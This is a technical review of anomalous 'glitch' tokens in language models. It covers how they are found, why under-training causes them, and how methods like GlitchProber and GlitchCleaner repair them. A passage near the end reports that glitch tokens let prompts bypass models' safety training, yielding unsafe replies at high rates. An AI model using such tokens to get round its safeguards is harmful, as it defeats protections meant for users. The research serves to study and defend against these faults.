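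Rumbelow and Watkins classed 133 of these tokens as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". One of the merely confused tokens was "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website" but readily wrote correctly when it didn't have to stand alone. The truly weird tokens made ChatGPT stall or write something unrelated, or made davinci-instruct-beta write something insulting, sinister or bizarre. Both kinds fail the repetition test, so the division depends on further prompts and on judgement. Rumbelow and Watkins called their definition somewhat fuzzy.

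A token stayed on the list only if both models failed to repeat it. The sweep tested ChatGPT only on tokens that davinci-instruct-beta had already failed to repeat. It was therefore good at finding tokens that cause problems for several related models, but 374 is not the number of anomalies in either model.

The wording of a wrong reply can also show where the repetition failed, which a record of only passes and failures would miss. When Rumbelow and Watkins prompted davinci-instruct-beta to repeat "TPPStreamerBot", it produced "TPP practition". It reproduced "TPP" correctly but failed at "StreamerBot", which is itself an anomalous token. ChatGPT's replies often broke off at such points.

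### Three definitions of failure

Later researchers automated the test but disagreed on what counts as failing it. Li and colleagues counted it as a failure if the model failed any one of three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it or counting its characters. Their prompts contained solved examples and the opening words of the reply, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string", to discourage the model from refusing or changing the subject.

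Spelling and counting tasks can reveal faults that repetition misses, but they also test other skills. A language model's input doesn't include a token's letters, so the model can easily misspell or miscount a familiar word. Llama 2 7B counted seven characters in "Bitmap" instead of six, and GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y". Both look like ordinary mistakes. Li and colleagues also found that their glitch tokens for Llama 2 7B made up 4.2% of all tokens in Alpaca-52k, a widely used set of instructions and replies, so many of them must be common.

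Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, measured probabilities instead of comparing text. They wrote three prompts that make a normal model very likely to produce the token. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows about twenty identical trials. Another asks what the token means, after an example in which the reply begins by quoting the word. The last simply repeats the token over and over. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and the program records the highest probability the tested token t receives at any step:

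m(t) = max over prompts k and steps j of pₖⱼ(t)

Land and Bartolo confirm a token as anomalous only if m(t) is below 1%. This is very strict. A token that always has a probability of 20% will never appear at temperature 0 if another token is always more likely, but it doesn't meet the condition. They acknowledge that some of the tokens they reject can still cause wrong replies.

In return, the test produces few false alarms. Land and Bartolo ran it on 49,575 tokens of OLMo v1.7, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and confirmed 191 as anomalies. Of these, 175 were among the 993 candidates they had picked out beforehand using the tokens' embeddings. The test confirmed 17.6% of the candidates and 0.03% of the other tokens, which served as a comparison group.

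Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, count a token only if the model fails to repeat it on every one of m templates. They define its failure rate as

fail(t) = (1/m) Σᵢ [the most probable next token after template i is not t]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. They use three templates and require fail(t) = 1. One template supplies the beginning of the reply up to the opening quotation mark, so the token should come next. They adapted the other two from Li and colleagues and from Land and Bartolo. The token with a probability of 20% would count as a glitch here, provided that it lost on all three templates.

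The last two definitions depend on whether the token itself appears, not just its text. If a model writes the correct string using several shorter tokens, a user sees a perfect repetition, but the token still fails the test. Comparing text is therefore closer to what users experience, while comparing tokens shows more directly whether the model can produce that vocabulary entry.

### Four counts for Llama 2 7B

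Meta's Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and at least four groups have tested it for anomalies. Besides the three above, Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, looked for tokens that their method could then repair. They sent the model a single request to repeat each token, beginning the reply for it but giving no solved examples. The counts are far apart:

| Source | Version | A token counts if | Tokens tested | Count |
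|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | base | its probability stays below 1% on three prompts | 639 candidates | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues | chat | it fails on all three templates | the search's first 2,000 | 532 |
| Li and colleagues | chat | it fails repetition, spelling or length | whole vocabulary | about 2,300 |
| Fan and colleagues | chat | it fails one repetition prompt | 31,771 | 4,743 |

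The figure of 2,300 comes from Li and colleagues' results for GlitchHunter, which found 1,494.4 glitch tokens on average at a recall of 65.03% (1,494.4 / 0.6503 ≈ 2,298). Their random baseline's precision of 5.61% gives a similar total, about 2,280, after correcting for what appears to be sampling with replacement. Without that correction, it gives about 1,800.

Fan and colleagues' count is more than 200 times that of Land and Bartolo, partly because the two studies tested different things. Land and Bartolo used the base model, which Meta had not yet trained for conversation, and tested only 2% of the vocabulary. Testing the rest would probably not have added much, judging by OLMo. Wu and colleagues' 532 is also not a total, since their search could have found more after its first 2,000 queries.

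It is less clear why Fan and colleagues found twice as many glitch tokens as Li and colleagues, who gave every token three ways to fail, including repetition, and so would be expected to find more. The most likely reason is that Fan and colleagues' prompts had no solved examples, which show the model exactly what to do. The two groups may also have differed in how closely a reply had to match the token.

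The rule for combining tests can greatly change the number of false alarms. Suppose an ordinary token fails each prompt 5% of the time, independently of the others. In a vocabulary of 32,000, one prompt produces about 1,600 false alarms. Flagging tokens that fail any of three prompts produces about 4,560, while flagging only those that fail all three produces about four. The difference is smaller in practice because failures aren't independent. A token that is hard to repeat in one wording is often hard to repeat in another.

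Recall figures have the same problem, because recall is the share of real glitch tokens that a method finds, and papers differ on which tokens count as real. GlitchHunter's 65% is a share of about 2,300 tokens. Against the 4,743 from Fan and colleagues, its recall could be at most 32%, and only if every token it found were on their list. GlitchHunter's developers reported that it found almost 1,500 glitch tokens in one chat model. When Wu and colleagues ran it on the same model under their own definition, it found 126 in 2,000 queries. A fair comparison of two search methods has to apply the same test to both, on the same version of the model.

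Some tokens fail under several definitions. Land and Bartolo list " Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files", among the confirmed tokens of the base model, and Wu and colleagues show the chat model answering "hello world" when asked to repeat "Mediabestanden". But a token confirmed in one model may be harmless in another with the same vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Li and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, which also share a vocabulary, and found only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, fewer than half of either model's total.

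### False alarms caused by the prompt

Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a space after a quotation mark, even when they repeat normal tokens. If the prompt asks for " table" in quotation marks, the model may write "table", which is a different token. A test for the exact token then records a failure, although any reader would accept the reply. To avoid this, Land and Bartolo varied the quotation marks and spacing across their prompts. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues, in their 2024 preprint, wrap each token in « and », which seldom appear next to it in ordinary text.

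A model with a strong tendency to write English may also replace a foreign word with its English equivalent on every prompt, even though it has learned the word well. Control markers can fail because the model was never trained to output them. The start-of-text marker of Jamba, a model from AI21, appeared throughout training, but only as input. Its highest probability in Land and Bartolo's test was about one in a hundred million.

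Refusals caused by safety training can also look like faults. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to repeat an offensive word, and it refused. They listed this as a symptom of a glitch token, although their definition excludes requests that a model would refuse for safety reasons. Testing a few other offensive words would have shown that the refusal was not specific to this token.

### Tokens that no text can produce

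A vocabulary can contain tokens that its tokeniser never produces. To find them, Land and Bartolo convert each token to text and tokenise that text again. If this produces a different token, they call the original unreachable. The usual causes are configuration errors and conflicts between learned tokens and those that developers added by hand. In Cohere's Command R model, more than 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens were unreachable.

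Typing the text of an unreachable token tests other tokens instead. A researcher can insert the token's number directly, but this tests an input that a user can't type. Most researchers therefore remove unreachable tokens before they start, together with control markers and tokens that contain only part of a character. Fan and colleagues removed 229 tokens from Llama 2 7B, 224 of them unreachable. Removing so few hardly affects a count of 4,743, but if all 224 unreachable tokens had been added to Land and Bartolo's count of 20, they would have made up more than 90% of the total.

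A reachable token can also be absent from a tokenised prompt that contains its text, because the tokeniser may merge its first or last characters with the surrounding text. The simplest safeguard is to tokenise the finished prompt and check that the token's ID appears in the result.

### Replies that change between runs

Fan and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and assumed that the same input would then always give the same output. This assumption is reasonable for a model run on one's own computer, though not guaranteed to hold, and it was wrong for davinci-instruct-beta. When Rumbelow and Watkins regenerated its insulting reply to "StreamerBot", the model often answered "I don't know what you're talking about" instead.

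Both of those replies are failures, so the variation doesn't affect the verdict, but it does matter for tokens that the model sometimes repeats correctly. If a token fails in half of all runs, a single run will fail to reveal it half the time, but five runs will all fail to reveal it only about 3% of the time. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. Repetition also gives ordinary tokens more chances to fail. If they fail in 2% of runs, and the runs are independent, almost 10% of them will fail at least once in five runs. Reporting how often each token failed is therefore better than counting every token that ever did.

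Land and Bartolo's threshold is less sensitive to rounding error, which can move a probability across 1% only if the probability was already extremely close to 1%.

### Testing without the weights

A behavioural test needs only a list of tokens and a way to send prompts. In January 2025, the LessWrong post *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* described such tests on the two models. DeepSeek had published the weights, but few people have the hardware to run models of that size. Willison (2025), in a blog entry with the same title, gives the prompt, which tells the model to repeat a string and nothing else. He says the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens.

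Many of the anomalous tokens were fragments, which the models completed. They turned "CHANTABILITY" into "MERCHANTABILITY", "reeNode" into "TreeNode", and "etheless" into "theless" or "nonetheless". By the standards of 2023, these tokens would count only as confused. The token " Nameeee" was much stranger, because the models interpreted it as an emoji or even a mathematical expression, neither of which completes the string in any obvious way.

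The token " Nameeee" begins with a space, and *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* warns that DeepSeek's official chat page removes spaces from the start and end of a message. Someone who pasted only the token there would be testing "Nameeee" without the space, and could wrongly conclude from a normal reply that " Nameeee" was not an anomaly.

Fan and colleagues later found failures on repetition, spelling and length in DeepSeek-V3-0324, an updated version with 685 billion parameters. The model failed two different tasks on the token "ennettuna", repeating it as "abcabcabcabc" and giving its length as 2 instead of 9. It spelled "ispiele" as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". That string is probably a piece of "Beispiele", German for "examples". If so, the model retained some of the word's meaning but not its spelling.

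If a company publishes neither weights nor a complete vocabulary, the tester also has to guess the candidates. Land and Bartolo took an official but outdated tokeniser for Anthropic's Claude models and searched it for long tokens contained in longer ones. Such a token may rarely occur by itself, because the tokeniser nearly always uses the longer one. They then asked each model to reformat Python code containing a list of "passwords" and to copy every value exactly. The passwords contained the candidates, sometimes after a short label so that the string wouldn't begin with a space. Some candidates caused errors in Claude 2.1, which probably received them as single tokens, but none seemed to affect the Claude 3 models, for which Anthropic had apparently changed the tokeniser.

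## Tracing an anomalous token to its cause and repairing it

Developers build a tokeniser before they train the model, and the leading explanation for anomalous tokens is that the two steps don't always use the same text. A string common in the tokeniser's text gets its own token. If little of that text is in the model's training data, the token stays in the vocabulary, but the model never learns what it means or when to write it. Land and Bartolo call such tokens "under-trained" and reserve "untrained" for tokens that clearly never occurred in the training data.

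### Usernames from a counting forum

Several of the tokens from 2023, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " Smartstocks", are the usernames of people who posted on r/counting, a Reddit forum where members count upwards together. Most comments there contain little more than the next number, and the keenest members posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. According to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, the user davidjl123 topped the forum's ranking with 163,477 posts. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* says that the tokeniser cut off the digits, which left the token " davidjl". GPT-4 repeated it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

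A language model learns very little from long lists of numbers, so a developer would have good reason to remove these comments before training. The names would then disappear from the training text, but their tokens would stay in the vocabulary. This is plausible for GPT-2 but undocumented. OpenAI's description of the model mentions no separate dataset for the tokeniser, and developers normally build a tokeniser on the model's own training text, because the tokeniser is meant to compress that text. If OpenAI did the same, the names could not have been removed between building the tokeniser and training the model.

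The evidence is better for StarCoder2, a family of models for program code, because its developers published the tokeniser's training data. Land and Bartolo traced several under-trained tokens to single documents. For instance, "Ostschwizertütsch" came from one source file that sorted the solutions of a word game by dialect. The algorithm that builds the vocabulary counts how often a string occurs, not how many documents contain it, so a single repetitive document can create a token.

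A tokeniser can also produce under-trained tokens when it is trained on the same text as the model, because the algorithm keeps the intermediate pieces of long tokens. Suppose " TheNitromeFan" occurs 1,000 times and " TheNitrome" occurs twice without "Fan". The algorithm first creates " TheNitrome", which occurs 1,002 times, and then joins it to "Fan". The finished tokeniser uses the longer token 1,000 times and the shorter one only twice. These counts are made up, but the real pattern was probably similar. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* points out that GPT-2 numbers its tokens in the order of their creation, and these two are numbers 42,089 and 42,090. The algorithm merges the most frequent pair first and made no other merge between these two, so " TheNitrome" must nearly always have been followed by "Fan".

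This explains fragments but not " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is not part of any longer token. Explaining complete names still seems to require some difference between the text used to train the tokeniser and the text used to train the model.

### What training does to a token that never appears

A token's input embedding e affects the model's predictions only when the token is in the input. If it never is, the gradient for e is always zero, and training leaves e at its random starting value. The exception is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step to stop them growing too large. With learning rate η and decay δ, each step then has the effect

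e ← (1 − ηδ)e

For η = 0.0003 and δ = 0.1, about 5% of the starting length remains after 100,000 steps. The embeddings of ordinary tokens shrink too, but gradient updates keep restoring their length.

Output embeddings behave differently, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary at every step. The loss is −log p of the correct next token, and its slope with respect to the output embedding uᵢ is

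(pᵢ − 1)h if token i is correct, and pᵢh if it is not

Training moves the embeddings against the slope of the loss, so the correct token's embedding moves towards h, the vector from the last layer, and all the others move away from it. An ordinary token is sometimes the correct one, but a token that never occurs in the training data never is, so its embedding only moves away. Unseen tokens all start with about the same small probability, so their embeddings receive nearly the same updates and drift in the same direction.

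Suppose two unseen tokens start at (0.02, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.02), which point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.8. If the pushes add up to (−0.8, −0.4) for both, the tokens end at (−0.78, −0.41) and (−0.81, −0.38), with a similarity of 0.999. Land and Bartolo suggest that the shared direction is useful to the model, which can give all these tokens very low scores at once by including one constant vector in h.

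With tied embeddings, the same vector represents a token at both the input and the output. If a token never appears in training, the input side doesn't update its vector, but the output side still does, so the vector moves in the shared direction instead of shrinking or staying where it started. When a user types the token, the layers receive this vector as input, although training never adjusted it for that purpose.

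A model can fail the repetition test because it doesn't recognise the token in the prompt, because it can't write the token, or both. Asking for the word without putting it in the prompt helps to separate these cases. "ゼウス", Japanese for Zeus, is a single GPT-2 token from the 2023 list. When someone asked ChatGPT in Japanese who Zeus was, it seemed to skip the name and replied that it was ChatGPT. But it wrote "ゼウス" correctly when asked who the father of Ares was. ChatGPT evidently had trouble reading the token, although it may have written the name with several shorter tokens instead.

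### Two indicators from the weights

Land and Bartolo turn this account into two ways of ranking a vocabulary without running the model. If the embeddings are untied, they use the length of the input embedding, |eᵢ|, and treat the shortest vectors as the best candidates. If the embeddings are tied, they first collect some tokens that they know to be unused and calculate the average u_ref of their output embeddings. They then give each token the cosine distance

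Cᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (|uᵢ| |u_ref|)

A value near zero means the token points in the same direction as the unused ones. Good reference tokens include placeholders that developers reserve for later, spare rows at the end of the matrix, and bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8. In both cases, Land and Bartolo ran their behavioural test on the top-ranked 2% of tokens, after removing those that no text can produce.

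The cosine distance doesn't depend on whether the unseen tokens are near the centre of the cloud. This is an advantage over searching near the centroid, which would have missed the anomalous tokens in GPT-2-xl. Its main disadvantage is that someone has to choose the reference tokens by hand. The length needs no reference tokens, but it depends on how the developers applied weight decay.

That dependence also lets us test the explanation. The first version of OLMo applied no weight decay to its embeddings, and embedding length was not a usable indicator there. Version 1.7 did apply it, and the embeddings of its unseen tokens have lengths near zero. The GPT-NeoX and Pythia models apply decay only to weights used in the current step, so the embeddings of absent tokens do not decay. The embeddings of their unseen tokens are short, but not close to zero. The explanation predicts each of these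 differences, so they support it better than a single correlation between length and rarity would.

Weight decay alone does not explain GPT-J's anomalous tokens. It should shrink their vectors to near zero, but they lie very close to the centroid, which is 1.72 from the origin. They are still shorter than ordinary tokens, which have a length of about 2, so ranking tokens from shortest to longest puts them near the top. The model may add the same vector to every token's embedding. Without this shared vector, " SolidGoldMagikarp" would have a length of only 0.06, compared with about 1.00 for a typical token, which is roughly what weight decay should produce.

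Rumbelow and Watkins had already suggested in 2023 that anomalous tokens stay close to their starting values, and that different starting values might explain why their positions vary between models. They proposed checking directly whether an embedding had moved by looking at copies of the models that the developers had saved during training.

### The check against real training counts

OLMo's developers know how often each token occurred in the training data, so Land and Bartolo could compare the indicators with the actual counts. All the indicators correlated strongly with frequency over ten orders of magnitude. A short embedding is therefore a sign of rarity throughout the vocabulary, not only among the rarest tokens.

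The ranking also saves most of the testing. In OLMo, the 993 best-ranked candidates included 175 of the 191 anomalies that the behavioural test confirmed, which is 92% of the anomalies for 2% of the tests. The choice of indicator made little difference. With each of five versions, some of which corrected for a direction common to all embeddings, the test confirmed between 175 and 179 tokens.

This recall applies only to Land and Bartolo's strict test, which uses a 1% threshold. Tokens the model almost never learned to write are, unsurprisingly, also rare in training. A token that the model knows but often misspells would pass this test, and there is no particular reason to expect the indicators to rank it highly.

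Unusual tokens can also have unusually long embeddings. *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* examines an open-weights model from OpenAI. Its longest embeddings include those of Thai football phrases and of a Bangkok district with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants. If these tokens had never occurred in training, weight decay should have shrunk their embeddings along with those of the unused placeholders. The tokens probably did occur, although the length of their embeddings doesn't show how often. One reader replied that length depends on many things, and that the weight decay argument holds only if the embeddings are untied and the decay is applied in a particular way. Someone who uses only length should therefore look at both the longest and the shortest embeddings, and find out how the developers trained the model.

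### One tokeniser, different training data

If the cause is a mismatch between two bodies of text, then the same vocabulary should contain more anomalies in a model whose training text is less like the tokeniser's. Land and Bartolo tested several models that share tokenisers:

| Tokeniser | Model | Embeddings | Confirmed anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | tied | 49 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | tied | 67 of 999 |
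| GPT-2 | GPT-J | untied | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | untied | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | untied | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | untied | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | untied | 175 of 993 |

GPT-J and Phi-2 use OpenAI's vocabulary, but other groups trained them on different text. They have more anomalies than either GPT-2 model, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is one of the additional ones in GPT-J. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training text, because the GPT-2 models have tied embeddings and GPT-J does not.

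The GPT-NeoX tokeniser gives a better comparison, since all three models that use it have untied embeddings. EleutherAI built this tokeniser on the Pile, a large collection of text, and trained GPT-NeoX and Pythia on the same collection. These two models have very few anomalies, and the most consistent one is "FFIRMED", presumably a fragment of "AFFIRMED". The Allen Institute for AI used the same tokeniser for OLMo but trained it on different text, and OLMo has more than ten times as many anomalies.

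The training text is not the only influence, though. Google's Gemma 2B and 7B share a tokeniser, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 anomalies in the smaller model and only 800 in the larger. A modest difference between two models could have many causes, but a tenfold difference between models of similar size is harder to explain without the training text.

Developers can also create a mismatch by preparing the same text differently for the tokeniser and the model. Yi 9B, a Chinese and English model, has under-trained tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programs often write a line break as a backslash followed by "n", so the tokeniser's text may have lost the backslashes and kept the "n". In GPT-2, the tab and carriage return characters appear to be untrained, although both are common in ordinary files, so users can trigger an anomaly with text that looks normal.

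### Tokens that did occur in training

The objection that the 2023 clusters were an artefact of GPT-2's tied embeddings is compatible with under-training being the cause of anomalous tokens. Rare tokens in GPT-2 do get their positions from the output side, so their positions should not be expected to be the same in a model with separate input and output matrices. But an unseen token in such a model still has an input embedding that training never adjusted. Most of the models in which Land and Bartolo confirmed anomalies have untied embeddings, so tying affects where anomalous tokens lie rather than whether they exist.

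A more serious objection is that many anomalous tokens did occur in the training data. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* searches OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, for these tokens' sources. The token " practition", which GPT models had produced in reply to other anomalous tokens, occurred in 13 places, mostly in misspellings or unusual forms such as "practitioning". The fragment "ortunately" also behaved like a glitch token, while " volunte" did not. The essay expresses doubt that developers excluded most of the glitch tokens from the training data.

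*Glitch Token Catalog* counts how many of OpenWebText's 20,610 files contain each token. Most, but not all, of the rare or absent tokens it tested behaved as glitch tokens. The counts only approximate how common each token was in the text that OpenAI used, which was not OpenWebText.

The objection rules out the claim that every anomalous token was absent from the training data, but a token can be under-trained without being absent. A model learns very little from thirteen occurrences in billions of words. Searching for a token's string can also greatly overestimate how often the model received the token. For example, "ortunately" is part of a very common word, but the tokeniser usually represents "unfortunately" with a longer token, so the model hardly ever receives the fragment by itself.

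Some of the replies from 2023 suggest that the models had learned a little about the tokens. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " Smartstocks" as "406", and both names belong to forum users who spent their time posting numbers. There is no reason to expect a number from a completely untrained embedding. A few occurrences, all next to numbers, could produce this association without teaching the model to spell the name. However, this interpretation rests on a few striking cases, and other evidence doesn't fit it. " SolidGoldMagikarp" comes from the same forum but was repeated as "distribute", and *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports a failed attempt to get GPT-2 to count by prompting it with such names.

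### Geometric explanations

Another explanation is purely geometric. A token whose embedding lies strictly inside the cloud of embeddings can never receive the highest score, as the experiment with random directions illustrated for GPT-J, so the model can't write it at temperature 0. This could well be the immediate reason for some failures, but it doesn't explain why the embedding is inside the cloud. Under-training does, because a vector that training has never moved in a direction of its own is likely to stay near the middle. The geometric explanation also applies only to output embeddings, so it can't explain why a model misreads a token in the prompt.

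In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025), Robinson, Dey and Chiang test whether the embeddings around each token form a smooth structure, as many methods of analysis assume. Many tokens in several open models fail this test, and they argue that a model's replies are likely to be less stable when the prompt contains such a token. This might help to explain anomalies among tokens that are not rare. But irregular surroundings are an internal anomaly, and a token can have them for reasons unrelated to under-training. One could compare the two explanations by checking whether, among tokens of equal frequency, those with irregular surroundings fail the repetition test more often.

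### Following the fault through the layers

A strange embedding affects the output only through the layers above it. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They prompted the model to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it failed on 6,425. They then compared its activations on these tokens with its activations on an equal number of normal tokens.

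Each layer of such a model has two main parts. Attention collects information from earlier positions, and its weights show how much each earlier token contributes. A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately:

output = (σ(xW₁) ⊙ xW₂)W₃

Here x is the vector at one position, σ is a fixed function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. Zhang and colleagues call σ(xW₁) the gate because it controls how much of the data xW₂ passes through. The gate and data values formed a compact group for normal tokens but were widely scattered for glitch tokens. The attention weights also differed between the two.

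To find where the difference arises, they calculated the Wasserstein distance between the two groups at each layer. This is the average distance the values of one group would have to move to match those of the other. In Llama 2, the distance was greatest in layers 19 to 31 of 32. Fan and colleagues found a similar increase in Mistral 7B, most clearly in the gate and data values.

Both research teams conclude that the later layers amplify the fault, but the measurements allow a simpler interpretation. The later layers prepare the next token, and the researchers had sorted the tokens by whether the model repeated them correctly. The model was therefore about to answer correctly for one set of tokens and incorrectly for the other, so the late activations should differ whatever the cause of the errors. Activations in many language models also grow with depth, which can increase the raw distance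 between the two sets even if their relative difference stays the same. A better comparison would include ordinary prompts that the model also answers incorrectly.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless used the differences to build a detector, GlitchProber. It prompts the model to repeat a random 10% of the vocabulary and records the attention weights, gate values and data values in layers 19 to 28. It reduces these to 75 numbers with PCA and uses them to train a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups. The classifier then labels each remaining token after one pass of the model. Finally, GlitchProber prompts the model to repeat every flagged token and drops those the model repeats correctly.

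This last step guarantees the published precision of 100%, so that figure isn't evidence of how well the activations identify failing tokens. Without the retest, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, averaged 0.52 over five models, compared with 0.86 for the full program. The activations therefore help predict which tokens will fail, but not reliably. The recall is also uncertain because another table in the same paper gives lower values, with an average F1 of 0.78.

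The effect of sample size is also odd. Recall on Llama 2 rose from 69% with a 10% sample of the vocabulary to 78% with a 70% sample. But sampling 70% of the vocabulary should by itself find about 70% of the glitch tokens. If the recall figures include these, the classifier found only about 27% of the remaining glitch tokens, compared with 66% with the 10% sample. A classifier usually improves with more examples, so the published description probably omits something about how the researchers calculated recall.

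### Pushing activations back to normal

GlitchProber also tries to repair the tokens, by making their MLP activations resemble those of normal tokens. It first selects two sets of neurons in the chosen layers: those with activations above 1 for more than 99% of normal tokens, and those with activations that never exceed 1 for normal tokens. When the input contains a glitch token, GlitchProber adds a number β to the activations of the usually active neurons and divides those of the usually inactive ones by a number α. It calculates α and β from the average differences between normal and glitch tokens.

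The repair worked for 4,021 of the 6,425 glitch tokens in Llama 2 (62.6%) and for an average of 50.06% across five models. With fixed values of α = 4 and β = 1.5, the average was 36.8%. The differences were large up to layer 31, but changing the layers closest to the output made the results worse, so Zhang and colleagues stopped at layer 28.

They also compared GlitchProber with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 on 3,000 examples of correct repetition. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GlitchProber lowered the score from 45.3% to 41.7%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing among the four options. When Fan and colleagues later repeated the comparison, fine-tuning lowered the score only from 46.4% to 42.3%. GlitchProber hardly changed Llama 2 in their test, but it reduced Yi-6B's score on school mathematics problems from 40.7% to 11.2%. The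 side effects depend on the model and how it is trained, so a repair needs testing on each model.

### A correction that switches on for listed tokens

Fan and colleagues' program, GlitchCleaner, learns the correction instead of calculating it from averages. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + λ(α/r)AB

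Fan and colleagues set both the scaling factor α and the rank r (the inner dimension of A and B) to 4. They apply the low-rank addition to the gate and data matrices of the later MLPs, which adds about 1.2 million parameters to Llama 2, or 0.02% of the model. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains any token on a list of known glitch tokens, and 0 otherwise. They train A and B by asking the model to repeat each listed token and giving it the correct answer.

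The table shows the percentage of glitch tokens that each program repaired, as Fan and colleagues report it:

| Model | GlitchProber | GlitchCleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.58 | 88.76 |
| Gemma 2B | 48.77 | 69.38 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 37.65 | 94.80 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.11 | 88.79 |
| Yi 6B | 53.27 | 92.68 |
| Average | 50.08 | 86.88 |

The two columns cover different sets of tokens. Fan and colleagues took GlitchProber's results from the original paper, and appear to have calculated most of its repaired-token counts by multiplying the old percentages by the lengths of their own lists. For Llama 2, they give 2,968 repaired tokens out of 4,743, which is exactly the rate Zhang and colleagues obtained on 6,425. The longer list came from a prompt that didn't supply the beginning of the answer, and may contain tokens that are easier or harder to repair. The gap of 37 percentage points is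 probably too large for this difference to explain fully, but its exact size is uncertain.

GlitchCleaner is also much faster than GlitchProber. In Fan and colleagues' test, the original Llama 2 produced 66 tokens per second, compared with 63 with GlitchCleaner and 12 with a simple version of GlitchProber.

The repair leaves the original model unchanged on prompts without a listed token, because λ is then 0. Fan and colleagues call it lossless for this reason, but Gemma's score on the mathematics problems fell from 10.99% to 9.33% after the repair, and its MMLU score rose from 38.14% to 40.27%. Neither score would be expected to change if the repair had stayed off throughout. It probably switched on for some questions, since Gemma's list contains 29,831 tokens, about 12% of the vocabulary. The changes were small on average, but a correction triggered by so many tokens will often affect ordinary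 text.

### Editing the embedding itself

If the fault is in the embedding, the most direct repair is to change it. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) do this in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* with GlitchEdit, which requires no further training. They had found that glitch tokens can bypass models' safety training. Editing the embedding layer cut the average rate of unsafe replies from 96.36% to 2.87% and left the models' general performance about the same.

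This isn't comparable with the repair rates of the other two programs, because a safe reply may still be incorrect. Replacing a token's embedding with that of a harmless word might well make the replies safe, but a model asked to repeat the token would then give the wrong word. A model that has learned to repeat a glitch token might still give unsafe replies to other prompts that contain it. Anyone choosing a repair should first decide which failure matters, then test for it.

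Tang and colleagues also report that the tokens cause unsafe replies in models with other tokenisers. Under-training of the original token alone doesn't explain this, because a different tokeniser will usually split the string into several pieces, and the new model has no embedding for the original token. The pieces could also be under-trained, or unfamiliar strings in general might weaken the models' safety training. Testing random strings of similar length on the same models, in the same prompts, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

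### What a successful repair proves

When GlitchCleaner repairs a token by changing the later layers, information about that token must still have been reaching them. If two tokens had produced exactly the same activations in layer 19, no change to the layers above could have made the model repeat each of them correctly. The tokens' embeddings must therefore still differ enough for the later layers to tell them apart. The repair doesn't show that the fault began in the later layers, since a correction can work anywhere between the cause and the output.

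GlitchProber's repair succeeds less often, but it gives more specific evidence about the cause. Its adjustments come from averages and contain no information about the answer for a particular token. When the adjusted model repeats a token correctly, it must already have been able to identify and write that token, and something else was interfering. This doesn't fit a token the model has never seen, and it suggests that many of the tokens in these experiments were not under-trained.

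The counts support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues' 6,425 glitch tokens make up a fifth of Llama 2's vocabulary, whereas Land and Bartolo's strict test confirmed only 20 in the base model. Fan and colleagues say that training repairs glitch tokens because they are essentially untrained. They also attribute the fall in Mistral 7B's glitch tokens, from 2,539 in version 0.1 to 1,020 in version 0.3, to more training data. But most of the tokens on their lists are probably ones that the models know but fail to repeat when prompted with one particular wording. Reporting the repair rate separately for tokens with the shortest embeddings would show whether the method also works on tokens that are really under-trained.

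It is also unclear how far GlitchCleaner's repair extends beyond its training examples. Fan and colleagues trained and tested it on the same tokens with the same request, and do not mention holding any back for the test, so the correction could have memorised the answers. Choosing the right token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so the answers for all 4,743 glitch tokens in Llama 2 amount to about 71,000 bits, which the 1.2 million added numbers could easily store. GlitchCleaner also repaired 94% of Llama 2's spelling failures and 92% of its character-counting failures, but only after separate training on each task.

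One could check whether the correction generalises by training it on 80% of the glitch tokens and testing it on the other 20%, with the switch on. If the model also repeated the unseen tokens, the correction would have to be more than a list of memorised answers. A second test could use the trained tokens in new requests, such as translating a sentence that contains one. Until someone runs these tests, the 86.88% figure measures only how well the model learned the particular exercise it was trained on.

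Changing the training data would give stronger evidence about the cause. One could train two small models with the same tokeniser and starting weights, but remove every document containing a chosen set of tokens from one model's training data. If those tokens became anomalous only in that model, the missing text would be the cause. Comparing OLMo with GPT-NeoX comes close to this, but the two models also differ in other ways.

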